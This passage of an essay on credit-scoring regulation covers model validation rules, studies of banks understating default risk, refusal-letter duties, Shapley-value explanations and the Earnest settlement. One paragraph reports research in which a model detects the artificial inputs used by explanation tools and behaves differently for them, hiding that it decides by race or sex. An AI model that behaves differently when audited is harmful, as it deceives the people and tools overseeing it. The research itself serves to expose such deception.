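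She begins with conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense and the evidence supports it. She reads the developers' reasons for choosing each input and checks that the data are "reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or market conditions". Here 9 per cent of applicants have irregular pay, but only 2 per cent of the people in the training data do. She also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how much the result changes. Suppose deleting one pay deposit raises an applicant's predicted default risk from 6 to 18 per cent. Under the guidance, an unexpectedly large change may mean that the model is unstable. But whether she finds this one unexpected depends on what she thinks a missing deposit means. If she assumes, like the developers, that it means a lost job, the model will seem to be working.

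Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank puts the model into use. Staff check that the incoming data are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also compare the model's results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. If the bureau rates several hundred of the refused applicants as good risks, staff should find out why. The agencies warned, however, that a mismatch may come from different data or methods rather than an error.

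Banks also had to study overrides, which are cases where an employee disregards the model. Suppose that last year loan officers approved 50 people, mostly seasonal workers, whom the model would have refused, and that two of them defaulted. If the model refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 15 per cent, its predictions implied at least seven or eight defaults in this group. The officers probably picked the best of the refused applicants, so the result may make refused applicants as a whole look safer than they are. Still, overrides give the bank repayment data on people the model rejected, which its other records lack.

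Outcomes analysis comes last. Its main form is back-testing, in which the validator compares predictions with results for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. After a year, the invented results for the 8,000 accepted borrowers look like this.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Normal range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 11–29 | 22 |
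| 2 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 28–52 | 37 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 63–97 | 84 |
| 4 (riskiest accepted) | 2,000 | 9% | 180 | 155–205 | 177 |
| All accepted | 8,000 | 4% | 320 | 286–354 | 320 |
| Refused | 2,000 | above 15% | – | – | unknown |

If the predictions are right, the number of defaults in a band should fall within 1.96 × √(*np*(1 − *p*)) of *np* about 95 times in 100, where *n* is the number of loans and *p* is the predicted default rate. The number of defaults in every band is within its range, and defaults rise from each band to the next. The model passes because it ranks the accepted borrowers correctly and gets the level of risk right.

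To see the fault, the validator has to split the fourth band. Suppose that 400 of its 2,000 borrowers have irregular pay. The model predicted 40 defaults among them and only 16 occurred, far below the normal range of 28 to 52. Among the other 1,600 it predicted 140 and 161 occurred, just inside the range of 118 to 162. The errors nearly cancel out in the total. The agencies told banks to use a variety of tests suited to the model, but did not specifically tell them to break results down by type of customer. A validator could therefore complete every step and approve the model without finding the fault, though a curious one could find it in several ways.

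### The 2026 replacement

The agencies issued the new text, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but with far less detail on each. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many or complex models may need it too. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as new and fast-changing. Neither version covers nonbank lenders.

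The law firms Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), compared the texts closely.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
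| How often to review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Who validates | Generally people who did not build or use the model, with attention to their pay and reporting lines | People independent enough to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and track how overridden cases turn out | No discussion |
| Models from vendors | Obtain evidence and test results, and plan for losing the vendor | Understand the model and monitor its results |

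The largest change in the 2026 guidance is that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but the agencies tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations". According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. A footnote in the 2026 text preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

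Suppose the bank stops validating its credit score. Under the old guidance, an examiner could criticise it for missing the annual review before any borrower had defaulted. Now she has to argue that the lack of validation is unsafe in itself, or wait until the bank loses money or breaks a law. This moves supervision partway from a process rule towards an outcome rule, but the outcomes that matter are losses to the bank and breaches of other laws. The 300 wrong refusals cause the bank no visible loss, and they may break no law unless an agency is willing to call them unfair.

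### Whose risk?

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC defined model risk as the chance of "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. Protecting customers was at most a side effect of this guidance. The definition could cover harm to an applicant who was wrongly refused, but the agencies' examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, and they wrote elsewhere that model risk "is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole".

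The 2026 guidance defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The applicants' $400 losses are financial consequences too, but the examples are again problems for the bank itself: financial loss, errors in its accounts, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. The list no longer includes damage to the bank's reputation. This matters a little for customers, because fear of bad publicity gives a bank a reason to care about people it treats badly even when they cost it nothing.

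The agencies also set out how a bank should decide which models need the most attention. The bank considers a model's exposure, which it can measure by the size of the portfolio, and its purpose. Neither depends on how many people the model turns away. If the 8,000 personal loans average $10,000, they are worth $80 million, or 0.2 per cent of the assets of a $40 billion bank. The credit score is immaterial by that measure, and a bank may only need to identify an immaterial model and monitor its performance. The score might rank higher because of its purpose, since models that manage a bank's financial risks generally count as riskier.

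The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, along with an appendix on "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues". The 1997 guidance bore directly on consumer lending.

Customers still benefit where their interests match the bank's. If a model underestimates the risk of default, the bank loses money and some borrowers take on debts they cannot repay, so validation that catches the error helps both.

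### German banks and the estimates that set their capital

The guidance rests on the assumption that checking a model makes it more reliable. The best test of that assumption comes from another use of credit models, setting banks' capital requirements. A bank's capital is the funding it gets from shareholders, who absorb losses before depositors and other creditors do. Supervisors require more capital for riskier loans, and capital is expensive, so a bank gains when its loans look safe.

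*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks after 2007, when the new international Basel II rules let them calculate their required capital from their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. The checks on these models were stricter than anything in SR 11-7. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, wait for the supervisor to approve it, and validate it every year afterwards. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample, generally the largest, applied.

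Supervisors approved the models portfolio by portfolio, which allowed a useful comparison. For several years the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and others whose capital did not. A company might also borrow from two of these banks, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that this company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been close.

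For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default probability were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates determined capital requirements than when they did not. In 237,985 yearly loan records under approved models from 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8 per cent, but 2.6 per cent of the loans defaulted. In the 59,000 records for loans not yet under approved models, banks predicted a default rate of 2.6 per cent, and 2.2 per cent of the loans defaulted.

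Behn and colleagues then divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported risk, much as the validator did with her score bands.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from reported risk | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
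| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent. The shortfall was worst among the loans that appeared safest, where a small cut in the estimated default rate reduces required capital the most. It was also worse at banks with thinner capital.

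The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, but they misestimated the level of risk. A validator who tested only the ranking would have passed them.

Banks charged more on the loans under approved models, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent for other loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher than they reported. Behn and colleagues estimated these rates for a smaller set of loans from repayment patterns and company accounts. They do not allege fraud, and they consider an innocent explanation: the bank with the most optimistic model tends to win the customer, so the risk estimates on its books will be too low even if nobody lowers them deliberately. The higher interest rates make it hard to believe that this is the full explanation. Supervisors may have missed the problem because they examined models one at a time, which left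 few loans for each test, and because they did not see the interest rates.

### American banks and shared loans

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a related pattern in the United States among large corporate loans that several banks fund together. The biggest banks each report their own default estimates for these loans to supervisors every quarter, so estimates for the same borrower are easy to compare.

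*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), a staff report, covers fifteen banks from 2010 to 2013 and loans of at least $20 million. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median for the same loan in the same quarter, and another's were 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a default estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. For a typical loan, the difference between a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could change the required capital by about a third.

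Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because a cautious bank might both hold more capital and estimate risk more pessimistically. The link between capital and risk estimates remained. It was stronger for private companies, where less public information exists and a bank has more room for judgment. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks were leaving information they had out of their estimates.

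The study shows that large banks still disagreed widely in the two years after the agencies issued their detailed instructions on validation. Because it measures disagreement between banks rather than accuracy, it cannot identify which bank was right. It also cannot show whether SR 11-7 helped, since it does not compare banks with and without the guidance.

The German banks understated risk most on their safest loans, but in the American data the link between low capital and low risk estimates was strongest for risky loans. Both groups of researchers attribute their results to the banks' wish to save capital. Because that motive can explain opposite patterns, each pattern is only weak evidence for it, and I put much more weight on the comparisons of the same borrower at different banks.

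### From corporate loans to consumers

These studies cover loans of at least €1.5 million or $20 million to companies, so they do not show that consumer credit scores are inaccurate. Safe companies rarely default, so an error can go undetected for years. The invented consumer example had 320 defaults in a single year, enough for a back-test to reveal a tenfold error within months.

Banks' incentives also differ between capital calculations and consumer lending. A bank saves money immediately if it understates a company's risk in its capital calculation, but it bears the loss itself if it understates a consumer's risk when deciding whether to lend. When it wrongly refuses a consumer, it overstates the risk out of ignorance.

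The German results are more relevant to any rule that makes lenders measure themselves and ties financial consequences to the result. The same banks made roughly accurate, slightly cautious estimates when nothing depended on them, and low ones when their capital requirements did. If a regulator fined lenders whose refusal rates for two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, each lender would have to decide whether to count withdrawn applications, incomplete ones and people it had turned away before they applied. Lenders could shrink the reported gap through these choices without lying.

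Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve this, because banks would adapt to those models too. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Plosser and Santos suggest giving banks a reason to report honestly. They cite research on self-reporting in which the expected punishment for hiding something has to be worse than the consequences of admitting it, which is the same deterrence condition applied to records instead of harm.

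Their research design might be useful to a consumer regulator. The regulator could create files for a thousand imaginary applicants, including some seasonal workers, and have each bank run them through its model. If one bank refused the seasonal workers and most of the others accepted them, the regulator would know which bank to investigate without waiting to see whether borrowers repaid. Disagreement would not prove that the unusual bank was wrong, and the method would miss a fault that all the banks shared.

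### Was the agencies' change justified?

The main argument for loosening the guidance is cost. Orrick reports that the 2011 guidance led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and organisational structures. It also reports that examiners and banks applied the guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks did not have to validate every model annually. The agencies described the replacement as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden".

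The old definition of a model increased the burden. Suppose a bank has 500 models and spends $20,000 a year reviewing each, or $10 million in total. If half of them are simple spreadsheets and fixed rules, the narrower definition saves $5 million and leaves every credit score under review. That is a good argument for changing the definition, but it does not explain why the agencies also dropped the annual review, most of the detail on independence, and the threat of criticism, all of which applied to the important models as well.

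The risk of box-ticking is a better argument for the wider changes. A validator can fill in every section of her report without finding the fault, as the irregular-pay example shows, and the German supervisors approved models that turned out to be badly wrong. Fixed procedures may also take up time that a good validator would spend investigating the odd result in band four.

Some of the 45 German banks used an advanced version of the rules, under which they estimated the size of losses as well as the chance of default. The gap between reported risk and actual losses was wider for those banks. Behn and colleagues conclude that more flexibility would be unlikely to reduce the underreporting.

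Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes Not Guardrails* that regulators should make firms manage the risks of AI themselves instead of prescribing how to build it. They compare this approach to walking a dog on a leash, which gives the animal room to explore but protects other people only "when a human retains a firm grip on the handle". The 2011 guidance already gave banks considerable discretion by telling them to scale their checks to the importance of each model. The 2026 guidance gives them more discretion and also weakens supervision, because supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it.

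The change also came at a bad time for borrowers, because a CFPB rule removing the effects test from Regulation B came into force three months later. Federal agencies therefore loosened both the process rule for banks' models and the main outcome rule for credit discrimination in the same year.

Large banks may keep most of their validation work anyway. They already employ the staff, bad models cost them money, and Sullivan & Cromwell advises them to keep protections in proportion to their risks. I expect them to keep back-testing accepted loans, because those tests protect the bank. I think they are less likely to keep analyzing overrides, because a bank that stops will see no loss in its accounts, even though this is one of the few steps that produced any evidence about refused applicants.

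## The duty to explain a credit refusal

The lender's records contain little about the 300 applicants it wrongly refused, but each of them should get an explanation. American law entitles every refused applicant to a letter, called an adverse action notice, that gives the lender's specific reasons. This is a process rule because nobody has to show that the refusal was wrong or did any harm. An applicant can have a valid complaint about an inaccurate letter even if the lender was right to refuse her.

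### What the letter must contain

Two federal statutes shape the refusal letter. One, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give its own reasons. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender can include its reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. Similar duties apply when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms.

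A lender must give the "specific" and "principal" reasons for a refusal. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. It may not leave out a principal factor, even one whose relevance would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. Under the regulation, a lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant missed the passing score. However, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

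Many lenders start from the CFPB's sample forms. The main one, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has a checklist of 23 reasons and a blank line for others. The closest match for the faulty model is "Temporary or irregular employment". Ticking it would be inaccurate, because the model assessed only whether a pay deposit arrived each month, not anyone's employment. A seasonal worker with a signed contract for next summer would think the lender had misjudged her job, when the actual reason was a gap in her bank records.

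The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender has relied on a consumer report, usually a credit bureau's file. Under section 1681m of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the lender must name the bureau, disclose any credit score used in the decision and the key factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal, which may differ from the key factors. For example, a bureau might have lowered her score because she had applied for several cards, while the lender refused her because of missing pay deposits.

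Her rights are weaker if the information came from a source other than a reporting agency. The same section then entitles her only to ask in writing, within 60 days, for the "nature of the information". PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that looks at rental history. If a reporting agency supplied the history, the applicant can get a copy and challenge it. If her landlord supplied it directly, the statute gives her neither right, even if the record contains the same mistake.

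### The two circulars and their withdrawal

Congress added the notice requirement in 1976. By 2022 some lenders were using models so complex that they could not tell which inputs had caused a refusal. The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, that not understanding their own methods was no defense, and that the law does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if it cannot then give accurate reasons. In a footnote, the Bureau warned that after-the-fact explanations of a model are approximations, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

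The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains how specific a lender's reasons must be. A lender may not choose the closest item on the sample form if it is not the real reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the Bureau thinks "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender used her profession only to predict her income. Likewise, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

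The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a batch of 67 documents, and both are in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It gave three reasons in the Federal Register (2025). It now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance. It is cutting back its own enforcement, so it has less use for guidance. And it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on documents that were not binding. It also said that much of its past guidance had strayed from the statutes, but did not say this of these two circulars. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

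The duty to explain a refusal still applies. The NCLC (2025) notes that the withdrawal left the statute, the regulation and the official commentary unchanged, and that a court can still adopt a circular's reasoning if it finds it persuasive. Judging by the summary in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the three changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 did not affect the notice requirements either.

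I think the central point of the 2022 circular is legally secure, because it follows almost directly from the requirement to accurately describe the factors the lender used. The profession example is more open to challenge, since a court could require a different level of detail. The footnote on explanation software is probably the biggest loss, because neither the regulation nor its commentary mentions such software.

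The Bureau's attitude had already changed once. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of case studies, describes how the Bureau under the first Trump administration shielded one company from enforcement while it experimented with outside data, and argued that Regulation B's "built-in flexibility" suited AI. A lender that chose a model in 2020 has therefore faced three official attitudes to the same sentence of the regulation. State attorneys general, other federal agencies and refused applicants can still enforce the Act, but a wrongly refused applicant who lost $400 has little reason to hire a lawyer.

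### Getting reasons out of a complex model

With a simple scorecard, the lender can work out the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Under the CFPB's commentary, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. It may also use another method if the results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

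A machine-learning model usually has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one input depends on the others. So lenders use explanation tools, software that summarises a complex model's behaviour by the weight of a few inputs. A common kind relies on a method from game theory. Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, worked out how to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the increase in winnings when they join. The increase depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this method to models under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

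The Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the values of a comparison person. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

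Suppose the lender's new model predicts the percentage chance of default like this:

*risk* = 2 + 3*G* + 0.1*D* + 2*L* + 0.05 × *G* × *D*

*G* is the number of months without a pay deposit in the past year, *D* is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments, and *L* is the number of late payments. Because of the last term, a month without pay counts for more when *D* is higher. Real models can have hundreds of inputs and no simple formula, but the method needs only their predictions.

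A seasonal worker applies for credit. She had two months without pay, spends 40 per cent of her income on debts and made one late payment. Her predicted risk is 2 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 18 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 15 per cent. The typical applicant had no months without pay, spends 20 per cent of income on debts and made no late payments, which gives a predicted risk of 4 per cent. The tool divides the difference of 14 percentage points among the three inputs by replacing some of the typical applicant's values with the seasonal worker's and recording what the model predicts.

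| Inputs that take the seasonal worker's values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Months without pay | 12% |
| Debt | 6% |
| Late payments | 6% |
| Months without pay, debt | 16% |
| Months without pay, late payments | 14% |
| Debt, late payments | 8% |
| All three | 18% |

With three inputs, the weights in the formula are ⅓ when the input joins first, ⅙ for each of the two ways it can join second, and ⅓ when it joins last. For the months without pay this gives

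⅓(12 − 4) + ⅙(16 − 6) + ⅙(14 − 6) + ⅓(18 − 8) = 9

The same calculation gives 3 for debt and 2 for late payments. The three values add up to the whole difference of 14, because Shapley values always sum to the difference they explain. The principal reason for the refusal is the months without pay, which have the largest value, 9.

### A different comparison, a different reason

The lender could instead compare her with applicants who only just passed, the other group in the Bureau's commentary. These applicants tend to have one weakness and some strengths that make up for it. Suppose the typical one also had two months without pay and made two late payments, but spends only 10 per cent of income on debts. The model predicts a risk of 14 per cent for that applicant, so the tool has only 4 points to divide.

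| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Months without pay | +9 | 0 |
| Debt | +3 | +6 |
| Late payments | +2 | −2 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

The principal reason is now debt, although the lender has not changed the model or any fact about the applicant. Her months without pay do not count, because the comparison person had them too, and her late payment counts in her favour.

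Both reasons are true. If she had gone one month without pay instead of two, her risk would have been 13 per cent and she would have got the loan. If her debt payments had taken 25 per cent of her income instead of 40, her risk would have been exactly 15 per cent and she would also have got it. Without the late payment, her risk would have been 16 per cent and she would still have been refused.

But the debt letter gives her better advice, because she may be able to pay down some debt but can't make a ski resort open in July. The letter about months without pay is more useful for finding the fault in the model. A lender might well prefer to cite debt, because it sounds like an ordinary, deserved reason and is less likely to prompt an argument. The German banks that lowered their risk estimates when their capital requirements depended on them had similar discretion. A regulator could limit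 lenders' discretion by requiring each one to fix its comparison group in advance and record why it chose that group.

### How far lenders can trust the tools

The arithmetic above needed only eight predictions, but an exact calculation with thirty inputs would need more than a billion. The software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. The Bureau's footnote was about this sort of approximation.

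In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools on credit models. The tools included products from seven companies and open-source tools such as SHAP. One test checked whether changing the inputs a tool had named moved the model's prediction. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind refusals, but no tool was best on every test, and the results depended heavily on how people used the tools. This is good evidence that a careful lender could already give defensible reasons in 2022. Models and tools have changed since, so it is weaker evidence about products on sale now.

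Explanation tools can also contradict each other. Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered this. Practitioners had no reliable way of choosing between methods and often went with the one that matched their intuition. This is a weakness for credit decisions, because a developer who wrongly believes that a missing pay deposit means a lost job will find an explanation that agrees with him more convincing.

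A dishonest lender could build a model that hides its real reasons from the tools used to explain it. Tools like SHAP run the model on artificial cases, such as a typical applicant given the real applicant's debts. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to tell real people from these artificial cases. Their model decided real cases entirely by race or sex, but switched to a harmless input whenever it detected an artificial one. In tests on three datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants, the tools often reported the harmless input as the main reason. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, a rival tool.

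This shows that lenders could deceive applicants, but not that they do. Building such a model takes deliberate effort and would leave evidence in the code. I worry more about lenders choosing a convenient comparison group, which takes no such effort and looks like routine work. The applicant cannot detect either, because she sees only her own letter, not the model. A regulator with access to the model could run its own explanation tool as an audit. SHAP at least calculates its weights from the model's predictions, whereas we cannot assume that a language model's written account of its own reasoning is derived from its predictions.

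### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the duty to explain a credit refusal comes from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has clarified both provisions in disputes about credit scores.

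The first case, SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), concerned Germany's main credit bureau. A lender refused someone credit after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe no explanation and the lender would not have the information to give one.

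American applicants face a similar gap. In the CFPB's sample letters, the lender tells the applicant that the credit reporting agency played no part in the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The applicant learns the key factors behind the agency's score, but if the lender relied mostly on that score, the useful explanation is split between the lender and the agency.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show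 the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

For the seasonal worker, this could mean learning that one fewer month without pay would have lowered her risk to 13 per cent and got her the loan. That is much more informative than "months without a pay deposit", which is all an American lender would have to write. It also avoids part of the comparison-group problem, because the prediction for a changed application does not depend on a typical applicant. But the lender still chooses which change to mention, and could mention only a change to her debts.

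The American duty is broader in other ways. It applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, while the European right is strongest when the decision is automated. American lenders must also tell applicants, without being asked, at least that they have a right to reasons, whereas Europeans have to know about their right of access and use it. In the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases, getting an answer took years and a ruling from the EU's highest court.

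### Four purposes

According to the court decisions and the 1976 Senate report that the Bureau cited in its 2022 circular, Congress wanted the notices to educate consumers, let them correct mistakes and discourage discrimination. The Bureau's 2022 interpretation also put pressure on creditors not to use models that nobody can explain. The duty serves some of these purposes better than others.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites analysts who argue that notices are rarely actionable or easy for consumers to understand. In the worked example, an applicant who reads "excessive obligations in relation to income" doesn't learn that a ratio of 25 per cent would have been low enough, so she could pay down a little debt, reapply and be refused again. A lender could test whether fuller letters help by sending them to a random half of refused applicants and comparing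 how many in each half reapply successfully. The test would cost little, and the lender would gain customers if the letters helped.

**Catching errors.** The notices work well for catching errors in the data. If a bureau has recorded someone else's bankruptcy in a customer's file, she can recognise the mistake and dispute it. Colorado will extend this from 1 January by making banks show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. But the seasonal worker's data are correct. She did go two months without pay, and the error lies in what the model inferred from that, so the right to dispute a report does not help her.

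She could still phone the lender and explain. If even one in ten of the 300 wrongly refused people did so, the lender would hear thirty similar explanations, probably enough for someone to check the model. If their letters cited debt instead, most of them would have nothing to dispute. So the chance of finding the fault depends heavily on the comparison group, which the lender chooses in private.

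A single refusal letter reveals almost nothing about discrimination, because a biased lender is unlikely to state a prohibited reason and a neutral reason may be a proxy for one. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, PYMNTS reported.

The letters would reveal much more if read together. In the example, 180 of the 300 wrongly refused people belong to an ethnic minority. Suppose that only those 300 people receive letters citing months without pay. That reason would appear in 26 per cent of the minority's 700 refusals and 9 per cent of the other 1,300. An investigator who saw those figures would know which input to examine first. But no applicant can assemble them, and lenders generally may not ask about race for personal loans, so an investigator would have to estimate applicants' race. The figures would also matter less in a federal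 case now that Regulation B no longer recognises the effects test.

The notices may do more by deterring developers from using inputs they would not want to disclose. One lender's executive, quoted in the same case studies, said the duty forces developers to ask whether they are comfortable "telling the world" what they rely on. That would plausibly keep out an input like the applicant's first name, but it would not keep out pay deposits, which any developer would be happy to defend.

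The duty to explain a refusal seems to have discouraged lenders from using opaque models. The case studies found that it makes lenders more cautious, may push them towards models that are easier to interpret, and has created a market for tools built to satisfy Regulation B. But these tools also weaken the effect, because a lender that can use them to produce plausible reasons for any model's refusals has less need for a model it understands. Since May 2025, the Bureau has had no published guidance that lenders should check those reasons.

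An interpretable model can also be wrong. The lender's original scorecard, with its dozen inputs and fixed points, would produce accurate, specific reasons for all 300 mistaken refusals.

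## Massachusetts and the lender Earnest: discrimination as an unfair practice

Earnest, an American student loan company, at first assessed applicants refinancing student debt with an easily understood scorecard whose inputs and weights its staff had chosen. One input was the default rate of the applicant's former college. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest would pay to settle a dispute over that input and several other parts of its lending.

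The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with Earnest through an *Assurance of Discontinuance* instead of suing. Earnest denied the allegations, and once again no judge tested the theory behind them, that discrimination in lending violates the state's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Federal agencies were by then abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that had usually covered such cases, so the settlement gives a first indication of how far a ban on unfair practices can replace it.

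### How Earnest chose its borrowers

An application generally went through a prescreen, a "quick decline" and a risk score. In the first two stages, Earnest applied "knockout rules", cut-offs that ended an application immediately. Applicants with higher scores got lower interest rates.

The college input was the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college from its former students' loan defaults. An applicant with a good salary and no missed payments could therefore lose points because other people from her college had defaulted. Campbell's office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms, but did not publish the size of the difference. Earnest had stopped using the input in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement.

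Until 30 June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule that automatically refused any non-citizen without a green card (permanent residence). It applied the rule at the prescreen, before applicants could submit a full application, and without considering whether they could repay.

Until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could overrule the model on approvals and prices, although the written policy allowed only a senior credit officer or a committee to make exceptions. The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Overrides can be useful evidence about people a model rejects, a point made in the 2011 bank guidance, but Earnest had no practice of recording them.

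Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. Such a model can look accurate because it matches past decisions made with the scorecard and by the underwriters, whether or not those decisions correctly predicted who would repay.

### Missing tests and inaccurate letters

Campbell's office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and never checked individual underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Earnest's policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the officer never received one. As at Rite Aid, someone who read only the policy would have thought the company was careful.

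Employees who refused an applicant by hand chose one to three reasons for the refusal letter from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the educational inputs that the models used, such as the college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree. Employees who could not find the real reason picked another, which made the letters inaccurate. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the application had been refused without being able to see how the model had reached that result.

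The gap in the menu also made the alleged discrimination harder to find. An applicant might well have complained if she had read that her college's default rate had counted against her, but she had no reason to if she was given a different explanation.

### Which law each claim used

Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law, bans unfair and deceptive practices. All the claims were under Chapter 93A, but three also relied on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on the reasoning that a breach of that Act also breaks the state law.

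| Conduct | Breach of the federal credit Act | Unfair or deceptive in its own right |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' unguided discretion | Not alleged | Alleged |
| College default rate | Alleged, as disparate impact by race | Alleged |
| Green-card rule | Alleged, as a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin | Alleged |
| Inaccurate refusal letters | Alleged | Alleged |
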